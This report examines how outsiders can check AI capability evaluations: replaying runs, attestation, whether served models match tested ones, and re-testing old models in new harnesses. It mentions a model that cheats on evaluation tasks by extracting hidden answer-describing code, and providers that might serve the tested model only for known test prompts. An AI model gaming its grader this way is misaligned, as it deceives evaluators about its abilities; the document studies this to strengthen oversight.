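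The auditor needs the model, the saved states and the training data for the steps it checks, as well as the same type of GPU and the same software. A client auditing its own fine-tuned model can probably get all this. A frontier developer would be much less willing to give an outsider its weights, so the replay would probably have to happen on the developer's premises or in some other protected place.

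The method could apply directly to elicitation by fine-tuning, where a developer says it trained a version of its model to do its best on a dangerous task. An auditor could check whether the training took place as described.

Replaying a run log would be easier in one respect, because each call to a model includes all the text the model needs, so an auditor can check call 300 without repeating the first 299. But the auditor needs that exact text, and Inspect's default settings keep the raw traffic for only a few calls. Replay also tests only the model's side of the conversation. If a tester forges a tool's output, the forged text becomes part of the model's input, and the model's next reply will match the log. Detecting the forgery requires a second log or re-running the tool.

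### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Language models often give different answers to identical input. A model scores every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects which one is chosen. At temperature zero the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer. But when the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero, it received 80 different answers. According to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, a summary of the work, the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged.

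The differences start with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. Rounding alone does not make a GPU unpredictable. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a GPU repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and gives identical results. But a server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the order of additions depends partly on batch size, so the answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

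A tiny rounding difference changes the output only when the top two tokens have almost the same score, which is likely to happen sooner or later in a long agent run. One changed word can then lead to a different command, which changes the rest of the run. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the effect as big enough to invalidate benchmark results that ignore it. *DiFR* (2025) explains that mixture-of-experts models have a further source of variation. These models send each token through only some parts of the network, and the choice of parts may depend on the other requests in the batch.

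Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting the main operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. A forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one job took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives the overhead as about 61.5%, which matches the extra time in that example and means about 38% less output per second. It reports an overhead of about 34% after the team behind SGLang, a program for serving models, improved the method.

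Reproducible operations can cause a larger slowdown on a shared server. In an experiment in *LLM-42* (2026), a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a reproducible answer, the whole batch had to use the slower reproducible operations, and output fell to about 415 tokens per second. *LLM-42* proposes generating all text at normal speed, then checking it with reproducible operations and redoing the parts that differ only for requests that need reproducible answers.

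This slowdown looks acceptable for capability tests, because a developer can run them on separate machines with no customers waiting, and only the runs that an auditor might replay need the slower mode. For tests above temperature zero, the harness must also save the random seed.

Keeping the ability to replay a run may be harder than paying for the replay. The fix guarantees identical results only on the same hardware with the same software, so an archive would need the exact serving program, and an auditor would need a working GPU of the right type years later. With a different GPU, the auditor has to accept near matches and decide how close they must be.

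### Hardware that signs for the test

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. When the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the software loaded into it and signs the hash with a key that never leaves the chip and that the manufacturer vouches for. An outsider can check the signature and compare the hash with the hash of the program they expected. This process is called attestation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that attestation could show that a particular safety test ran and gave a particular result.

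Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that runs tests inside an enclave. The auditor supplies the test code and questions, and the developer supplies the weights. Both encrypt their files so that only the enclave can open them, and the auditor never sees the weights or the developer the questions. The enclave hashes everything it receives, runs the test, signs a statement linking those hashes to the score, and publishes the statement in a public log. Someone who later obtains a checkpoint can hash it to check whether it is the model that got that score.

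The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, through three benchmarks (general knowledge, summarization and toxic output) in an Amazon enclave without a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. At the prices in the paper, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU ($5.80 per 100,000 tokens against $0.12). The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's introduction is for a plain processor without the enclave. Because of memory limits, the researchers also rounded the weights to four bits. On the knowledge test MMLU, the enclave version scored 51.4% and the GPU version 58.9%, a gap the researchers attribute to the rounding and a different context size. A setup that lowers scores is unsuitable for testing dangerous abilities, because it could make a model look weaker than it is.

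Newer GPUs have their own enclave mode, which removes most of this penalty. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models on up to eight GPUs in one machine and measured a slowdown of 1% to 3% with well-chosen settings. Standard software without those settings was 30% to 40% slower, and training was 10% to 13% slower. Both work for Confidential.ai, and they measured only speed, assuming the hardware was secure. They also did not test models spread across several machines, as the largest frontier models may need to be.

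Using enclaves moves trust to the chip manufacturer. Its signing keys must be safe, and its isolation must hold against an operator with physical access to the machine. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on enclaves and suggest running the same test on hardware from different manufacturers, so that an outsider needs to trust only one of them for the result. However, each extra manufacturer weakens secrecy, because a single broken enclave can leak the weights or the questions.

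Their prototype also signs only the overall score, so an auditor can confirm that the model scored 51.4% but not which answers it gave. For later re-examination, it would be better if the enclave hashed the full run logs and included that hash in the signed statement.

Enclaves could also reduce the collusion problem with a second log. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent service that must log every disclosure of user data before sending it. The log runs in a separate enclave, so the company operating the service cannot secretly edit it. To stop the operator from writing to one log and showing users another, the service is tied to a single log with its own key, which users check before they send anything. Logging added 0.44% to the time agent tasks took. A test harness could report to such a log, although the design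 relies on the hardware manufacturers and on somebody having reviewed the code, and it does not cover attacks that infer secrets from timing.

An enclave shows which program ran, but the program may still be faulty. SWE-agent would drop the same tool calls inside an enclave, and the signature on its log would still be valid. Enclaves also can't force an operator to let a run finish. A developer that can see how long a run is taking or monitor its network traffic may be able to guess that a test is going badly and switch off the machine before it signs a result. An auditor would notice only if the developer had registered beforehand how many runs to expect.

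## Whether the model on sale is the model that was tested

A log that passes every check in the previous section still describes only the tested model. Customers use whatever the developer serves under that model's name, which has differed from the tested model in several well-documented cases.

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, the preview scored 75.7% within a computing budget of $10,000 and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. The medium run returned only 93 of 100 answers, and ARC Prize marked the missing seven as wrong. If all seven had been right, the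 score would still have been only 60%.

OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. It could process images, had less computing time per question and had been tuned further for chat and other products. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but did not train the released model directly on that dataset. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each difference contributed to the drop. An auditor with the preview's checkpoint could run it on the released model's computing budget, which would at least isolate the effect of computing time.

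The Llama 4 case looks worse for the developer. When Meta announced the model family in April 2025, it advertised Llama 4 Maverick with a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. Meta credited the rating to "an experimental chat version" in the announcement, which Willison reproduces in *Llama 4*. LMArena's operators later said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They also published over 2,000 of the votes, and the answers in them were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The version Meta released to the public entered the ranking in 32nd place.

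Meta had other versions to choose from. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted 27 private Meta variants on the main LMArena site in March 2025 alone, and 16 more on its image leaderboard. LMArena did not require developers to publish the results of private variants. If a developer submits 27 equally good variants, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high.

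Outside evaluators other than METR have also received early snapshots. When US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government testing institutes, evaluated OpenAI's o1, their version lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public model. It also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, which they tried to work around. The missing safeguards could have raised the scores and the faults could have lowered them, so a reader can't tell whether the scores are too high or too low.

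A model can also change after release. In April 2025, users noticed that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, had become unusually flattering. OpenAI blamed a training update that gave too much weight to users' immediate approval, and withdrew it within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so a researcher who had tested it a week before the update couldn't know whether the results still applied.

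### A survey of nine providers

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined whether outsiders could notice such changes from public information. They define a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects its behaviour for users and that the provider does not disclose. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on 29 questions, including whether customers can select a fixed version and whether the changelog describes changes in behaviour.

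The mean score was 16.4 out of 37 points, and scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Seven hosts, which run other companies' models, answered a separate set of four questions. Six met three of the four criteria, and Fireworks AI met two.

These totals combine very different things, including how much notice a company gives before it retires a model. The part that matters most for re-examining a test is the chain of custody, an unbroken, checkable link between the tested model and the model on sale. Abraham and Bucknall took each provider's latest safety evaluation and checked three conditions:

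1. The document names a unique identifier for the model it evaluated.
2. Customers can still reach that identifier through the provider's API, the interface through which programs send requests to the model.
3. The document describes the method in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the evaluation.

None of the nine met all three. The paper doesn't say how many met each condition, but it gives results for related questions:

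| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Offers versioned or dated model names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a fixed version that customers can select | 5 of 9 |
| Names the exact version it evaluated | 1 of 9, in part |
| Lets an outsider trace an API response to the matching evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 of 9 |

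Most of these companies evaluate their models and publish the results, but they don't link those results to the models on sale. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Its API offers a dated snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card does not specify which snapshot produced the results. DeepSeek used one name, deepseek-chat, for ten successive releases over nineteen months.

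Anthropic came closest to showing that the model on sale is the one it tested. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, which has a fixed identifier in the API. However, some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest scores across several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. This is a sensible way to look for the worst case, but it means that some of the reported scores are not those of the released model.

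The score of zero for tracing a response to its evaluation depends on how strictly one reads the question. The paper first defines tracing as matching a response to the right evaluation using only public information, and Anthropic's card arguably comes close to meeting that definition. When Abraham and Bucknall explain the score, they also require a way to verify that the provider is serving the same weights, system prompt and filters that it evaluated. Any provider could meet the first standard by printing the snapshot's identifier beside each result. The second is much harder to meet because it requires technical proof.

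The model host Replicate shows that fixed versions are practical. It identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so a tester can record the hash and return to the same version later. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the files that the hash identifies.

Only one person scored the providers. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but did not score the providers independently. The paper is also slightly inconsistent, giving the number of providers that document behaviour changes by version as four in the text and three in the score beside it. Since the survey used only public evidence, a zero means that no such evidence was found. A provider with a zero could still have an excellent internal record linking its tests to its products, which would help an auditor with a legal right to see it.

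### What a model name refers to

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, argue that the problem arises before the question of whether a test was good. A claim such as "this model refuses to help with weapons" contains two assertions. The first is that a configuration (the weights and everything around them) behaved that way in the test. The second is that the name in the claim still refers to that configuration. If the second is false, the claim may still be true of a system that nobody can find again.

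A name can be called stable over a given context, such as a period of time or a group of users, if it leads to the same configuration throughout. Git, the program that most software developers use to track versions, has both stable and unstable names. A commit's name is a hash of its content, so it always refers to the same thing, while a branch name is updated to point to each new commit. The names of hosted models often work like branch names, although safety reports use them as if they were commit names.

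To see whether providers already supply anything better, they examined the system_fingerprint field, which OpenAI describes as identifying the configuration that served a request. Between March and May 2026 they collected 11,600 fingerprints for each of six model names, using the same prompt, a fixed seed and temperature zero. The name gpt-4.1 returned 223 different fingerprints. The most stable name, the dated snapshot gpt-4o-2024-05-13, returned 37, and its most common fingerprint appeared in only 18.8% of responses.

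This means the field can't be used to identify a tested model, but it doesn't show that the models changed. Ristea and Mavroudis count a name as unstable only if it leads to materially different configurations, and OpenAI doesn't document exactly what changes the fingerprint. A new server or a software update might change it without noticeably affecting the answers. OpenAI has also deprecated the field and left it out of its newer interface.

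### Comparing two sets of answers

An outsider who can't see the configuration can still check whether the answers have changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a statistical two-sample problem. The tester collects answers from a reference model and from the API, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same source. Even two sets from the same model will differ, so the test has to measure whether answers differ more between the sets than within each set.

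In a made-up example, a tester sends one prompt about the weather three times to each model:

| Reference model | API |
|---|---|
| It is very cold | It is cold today |
| It is quite cold | It is cold today |
| It was very cold | It is cold outside |

The similarity of two answers is the share of positions where they have the same word. "It is very cold" and "It is quite cold" match in three of four positions, so their similarity is 0.75. The average similarity is 0.67 among the reference answers, 0.83 among the API answers and 0.42 between the two sets. The distance, which statisticians call the maximum mean discrepancy, is

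(average within reference) + (average within API) − 2 × (average between sets)

or 0.67 + 0.83 − 2 × 0.42 ≈ 0.67. For two sets from the same model, it would be close to zero on average.

To find out whether 0.67 could be chance, the tester recalculates the distance for every way of dividing the six answers into two groups of three. Only 2 of the 20 divisions, the original and the one with the two groups swapped, give a distance as large as 0.67. Chance would therefore produce such a result 10% of the time, which is above the usual 5% limit. Three answers per side can never meet that limit, but four could, since there are 70 ways to divide eight answers and 2 in 70 is 2.9%.

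Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, with an average of ten answers to each and up to 50 tokens per answer. They tried the test on models whose weights they had rounded to fewer bits, and on models with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). With false alarms limited to 5%, the test had a median chance of 77.4% of detecting the change, though it was much weaker when the weights were rounded only to 16 bits. It also detected further training more than half the time, even after only 42 steps.

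They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 against the weights Meta had published. Eleven gave significantly different answers, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity failed every test, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo was. Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and that the company did not see the results before publication.

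A model can answer differently without being more or less capable. On a coding benchmark, the distance between two services' answers explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores. A flagged model therefore needs a new capability test, which may find nothing alarming.

The audit of Llama models was possible because Meta publishes their weights. For a closed model, the reference can be a set of earlier answers from the same API, and the people who ran the capability test are well placed to collect them. Ten answers to each of 25 prompts, at 50 tokens each, would make a reference of 12,500 tokens, or roughly 50 kilobytes. After the release, anyone with that file could compare it with the product's answers. This may be the easiest useful record to preserve from a test. The answers must be collected under the settings customers will use, because the same weights will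 produce different answers with safety filters off and a different system prompt.

Other versions of the test use different evidence. *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often the models choose each tool. If the tested model picked a web search over a calculator 70% of the time and the served model does so 50% of the time, the squared distance for that prompt is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. This suits agents, whose hacking ability depends on tools. Another test, by Zhu and colleagues, uses a local reference model's probabilities to rank one API answer among about 100 of the reference model's answers. If the two models are the same, the API answer is equally likely to land at any rank. As *DiFR* notes, this requires the reference model's probabilities, so testing a closed model would need the developer's help or a preserved checkpoint.

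Even a simple comparison of answers can raise contractual problems. Six of the nine providers in the *Silent Updates* survey either explicitly restrict benchmarking or prohibit competing uses broadly enough to cover it. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith benchmarking in the public interest.

### Fingerprints and drift

Fingerprinting tries to identify which of many known models is behind an API. LLMmap does this with eight carefully chosen questions and, according to Ristea and Mavroudis, tells 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues applied such checks to shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. Guan reports that nearly 46% of the services Zhang's group checked failed the test. The group had found 17 such services mentioned in 187 research papers, so some published results may describe the wrong model.

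Billing data can help identify the model behind an API. Many APIs report how many tokens each prompt contained, and the count depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, which differs between model families. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) used these counts to investigate Ox Alpha, a model that an unnamed company put on the platform OpenRouter in August 2026. Ox Alpha's token count was consistently 75 higher than GLM-5.3's for the same prompt, whether the prompt was short or long. This suggests that the two share a tokenizer and that Ox Alpha adds hidden instructions of fixed length. Three unrelated models also showed a constant or nearly constant gap on short prompts, but the gap varied over a fuller set that included long ones.

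This, together with details such as the maximum prompt length, pointed Xi to the GLM-5.3 line. Three days later the developer, Z.ai, revealed the model as GLM-5.3-Flash. The older GLM-5.2 also passed the tokenizer test because it uses the same tokenizer. The method can identify a model family, but it would almost certainly not distinguish a tested checkpoint from a slightly later one of the same model.

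Ristea and Mavroudis see this as a general limitation. A method designed to tell GPT from Claude averages over small variations within each model, which are what an auditor looking for drift needs to detect. The alternative is to compare the API's answers with its earlier ones at regular intervals, but then false alarms accumulate. At a 5% false alarm rate, a daily test would raise about 18 alarms a year for a model that never changed. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real changes, unless the tester pays for more answers.

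Behavioural tests also depend on the provider not recognizing them. A provider that knew the saved prompts could serve the tested model for those prompts and a cheaper one for everything else. Testers can disguise their traffic by varying accounts, locations and prompts. Cai and colleagues, cited by Ristea and Mavroudis, nevertheless concluded that software tests from outside do not reliably detect subtle substitutions.

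### Checking the computation

Stronger evidence requires help from the provider. One scheme, TOPLOC, uses activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing text. The server records a compact code of the largest activations in the model's last hidden layer at regular intervals. A verifier then runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and checks that the activations agree within a tolerance. The tolerance allows for small differences caused by rounding, while a different model or prompt causes larger ones.

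Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that schemes of this kind assume the verifier has the weights, the full prompt and the random seed, none of which a customer of a closed model has. An auditor with access to a sealed checkpoint would have the weights. If the provider had saved the codes and prompts for customers' requests, the auditor could check whether the sealed model had produced a disputed answer.

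A zero-knowledge proof would let anyone check, without seeing the weights, that the model on sale is the one that was tested. Such a proof shows mathematically that a computation was carried out correctly and reveals nothing else about its secret inputs. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights and attaches a proof to each answer. Making the proofs is slow. Gao and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which proving a single prediction by a small image-recognition network took 41 minutes. Later systems such as zkLLM (2024) adapted the technique to language models. FlashProve, which Song considers the most efficient earlier system, takes 71 to 93 times as long per GPU to make a proof as an ordinary eight-GPU server takes to read the prompt.

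These systems also verify a version of the model that calculates with integers, while the servers customers use calculate with rounded decimals. On some long answers their outputs eventually differ, and an honest provider then can't produce a valid proof.

Song's system checks the calculations the server actually performed, allowing a small rounding error at each step. To save work, it proves only randomly chosen parts of the computation. If half of the work behind an answer is wrong, the probability that 105 random checks all miss it is 0.5^105. Even if a dishonest provider made 2^64 attempts, the probability that any would succeed is below 2^−40. The system uses separate sets of checks for different kinds of work, so it needs 315 in all.

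At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation for every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times as much proving work. Song argues that common ways of cheating, such as switching to a smaller model, affect nearly all of the computation. But Song also describes an unusual trick, not covered by the system's guarantees, that could avoid roughly 70% of the work of reading a prompt without exceeding the limit.

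The full system has run only on small models. Generating a proof for Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, took about 450 seconds of GPU time in the weaker of two security modes. The proof was 8 megabytes, and checking one of that size took about 10 milliseconds. On a model with 30 billion parameters, Song has demonstrated only part of the check, with that part of the weights made public. The proof of secrecy for the fastest version is also incomplete. *FlashProve-Next* is a preprint by one independent researcher, so these figures need outside confirmation.

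The methods ask for different kinds of cooperation. The last row refers to the hardware enclaves in the previous section.

| Method | What the outsider needs | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | Saved answers from the tested model | Nothing beyond normal access |
| Tokenizer fingerprint | Access to candidate models | Report token counts |
| Activation codes | Weights, full prompt and sometimes the seed | Record the codes |
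| Zero-knowledge proof | The published commitment | Commit to the model and make proofs |
| Enclave attestation | Trust in the chip manufacturer | Serve the model from enclaves |

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 defences for AI services and found that customers could not, on their own, adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider. Developers are unlikely to pay for these protections voluntarily, so widespread use would probably require a large customer or a regulator to insist on them.

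A proof for a customer's answer also cannot show that the answer came from the tested model unless the test answers carry proofs too. If an outside evaluator receives proofs during the capability test and records the commitment, a customer whose answers verify against the same commitment knows that they come from the tested model, within the system's tolerance.

### The same weights in a different product

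Even if the weights match, the product may behave differently from the tested model because the system prompt and filters can differ. For example, Azure turns on content filters by default for OpenAI's models, while OpenAI's own API does not apply those filters. Routing software may also send some requests to another model, and none of the nine providers in the *Silent Updates* survey reveals in its API responses which route a request took.

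The reasoning budget, which limits how much text a model may generate while working on a problem, can affect performance as much as switching to a new model. In ARC Prize's tests of the released o3, moving from the low to the medium setting raised the score from 41% to 53%. If a developer tested a model at a low setting and later offered customers a higher one, the product could have abilities that the tested version lacked, even with the same weights.

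Which components matter most depends on the claim. The weights, budget and tools matter most when the claim is about the most a model can do, because a good test of dangerous abilities turns the filters off. If the claim is that the product refuses dangerous requests, the filters and system prompt may matter more than the weights. A developer could loosen the filter that made the product safe and still prove that its weights had not changed.

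FlashProve-Next covers part of this, because its commitment includes hidden prompts and the rule for choosing tokens. Its first version does not cover a separate model that acts as a filter, which would need its own commitment and proofs. Guan's signed receipts also cannot show that a request reached the model without a hidden prompt.

A simpler partial remedy is to keep a dated list of every component. Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers log and disclose, within a fixed period, any change to system prompts, filters, routing, tools, reasoning budgets and several other components. If each entry carried a hash and an outside timestamp, an auditor could look up the configuration on the day of an incident. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and authorities in Europe and the United States responded. Ristea and Mavroudis write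 that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem, information that an accurate log of this kind would have provided.

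## Testing an old model again with newer methods

If an auditor has established that the model on sale is the one the developer tested, the next question is why the test missed the ability. Regrading the old runs, as Anthropic did with BrowseComp, can change the verdict on what the model did, but finding out what it could have done requires running it again.

### Marking old runs again

The evaluator METR measures models by their time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. It gives each model about 230 tasks, usually eight times each, marks every attempt as a pass or a fail, and fits a curve to the marks:

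p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In a March post, METR (2026) explained that a fitting mistake had made every curve too flat. The horizon is sensitive to the curve's slope, β. If a model solves 80% of one-hour tasks, its horizon is 10.1 hours when β is 0.6 and 7.2 hours when β is 0.7. Correcting the mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, without any new runs.

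The post also reports other reasonable analyses of the same data. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all the tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes without the public ones, mostly because it did very well on a few public AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. Surprisingly, counting the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve could then be steeper. A developer with a danger threshold of ten hours could therefore have placed Opus 4.6 above or below it, depending on which reasonable analysis it chose.

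An auditor can check this kind of choice with a small table of pass marks and task lengths. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to its raw data and analysis code, and keeps the older estimates beside the current ones.

Pass marks are not enough when people disagree about what counts as a pass. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts such attempts:

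| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art. For a test of dangerous abilities, I would not be comfortable with any single rule for scoring cheating, since a model that breaks into its own grader has failed the task but has also shown some skill at hacking. An auditor with the logs can apply whichever rule suits the question. However, METR believes the wording of the prompts and tasks also affects how often models cheat, and only new runs could test that.

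An outsider who has only a model's scores on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 can't tell whether a higher score reflects better play or a change in the scoring rule. The benchmark consists of small games without instructions, and a model's score on each level is (h/a)², where h is the number of actions a human needed and a is the number the model took. At first h came from the second-best human player. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), h became the median player's count on 14 April 2026, and the cap on h/a rose from 1 to 1.15. If the second-best player needed 10 actions and the median player 15, a model that took 30 actions would score 25% instead of 11% for the same play.

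The Decoder reported the launch scores in March, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark, gives the revised ones:

| Model | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Grok-4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

Neither announced change can lower a score, because the median player never needs fewer actions than the second-best. GPT-5.4's score fell anyway, so something else must have changed. The changelog lists new versions of 15 games but not whether ARC Prize ran the models again. The scores are tiny and of little consequence, although Opus 4.6 did overtake Gemini. Anyone with the March logs could recalculate the scores under the April rules and see how much of each change came from the scoring.

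### The same model in a different harness

A finished model can do more when it is given better tools. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated how much extra training compute would match the gains from various techniques applied after training. According to Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, some of these techniques improved performance as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in training compute would.

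Gundlach and colleagues also compared 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same model in several harnesses. In the most extreme cases, a specialised harness matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the price. After accounting for cost and benchmark, differences between harnesses explained more of the variation in performance than differences between models did. But on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, switching harness improved some models' performance and worsened others'. The comparison mostly uses a single general harness as its baseline, so if that harness were weak, the specialised ones would look better than they are.

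The largest effects in recent tests come from ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises old messages instead of deleting them. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

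OpenAI reported these figures itself and had an interest in a higher score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 was tested on a harder, semi-private set of games. The fair comparison for measuring the effect of the settings is between Sol's 38.3% and its own earlier 13.3%.

Better evidence comes from ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games, which produced the 63% and 99% quoted earlier. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* includes these results:

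| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two figures usually quoted, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best score on each harness and come from different effort settings. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 points to about 80. Lower spending doesn't explain the weaker result, since the maximum-effort run cost $26,098 on the Standard harness and $17,332 on the other.

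A more elaborate harness does not always help. In February, METR (2026) compared its own simple harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, then recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code gave a longer horizon than METR's harness in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex did so in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Raising Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million tokens to 32 million barely changed the result.

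The results are compatible if performance depends mainly on whether the harness withholds something the model relies on. Sol and Astra rely heavily on private reasoning, which the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness took away. METR's simple harnesses apparently provided most of what Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 needed. An auditor who suspects weak elicitation should therefore check whether the old harness cut off something the model needed, such as memory, a tool or time, before building a sophisticated one.

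Custom harnesses raise another problem because their designers can build their own knowledge into them. In *ARC-AGI-3*, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a version of one game without a harness and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had developed using a few public games. On another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. ARC Prize also published a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves, so its score doesn't measure any model's ability.

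### Re-measuring models years later

METR has gone further than most evaluators in retesting older models. In January, it moved to a larger set of tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models in its earlier series (METR, 2026). It left out the others partly because some were no longer publicly available. It ran two models, o1-preview and an early GPT-4 snapshot, on the new tasks before their provider retired them.

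GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the time horizon of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Most of these changes come from the new tasks and chance, so they are not evidence that METR elicited GPT-5's capabilities poorly the first time.

METR had also moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to UK AISI's Inspect. To isolate the effect of this change, it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. GPT-4o and o3 scored slightly but significantly higher in Vivaria. On the new tasks, the three models that METR ran in both systems had nearly identical time horizons. Anyone re-testing an old model should expect some differences of this kind and should not assume that the newer software gives the more accurate score.

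### What an API allows and what needs the weights

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave each possible next token. White-box access includes the model's activations and the ability to train it further. They point out that independent replication requires stable access to the same model after newer ones have replaced it.

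The levels correspond fairly well to what an auditor may want to try:

| Method | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Marking old runs again | Logs and scoring rules, no model |
| New prompts, tools or harness, larger budgets, more attempts | An API that still serves the old checkpoint |
| Testing without refusals or filters | The same, plus a helpful-only version and control over the filters |
| Estimating rare answers from token probabilities | Grey-box access |
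| Fine-tuning, or reading and changing activations | The weights, or a developer willing to run the work on them |

Most of the experiments above needed only API access. A developer can also allow fine-tuning without sharing the weights, by offering training through a controlled interface. But someone must still have the weights, and a model kept available for chat may not be available for training.

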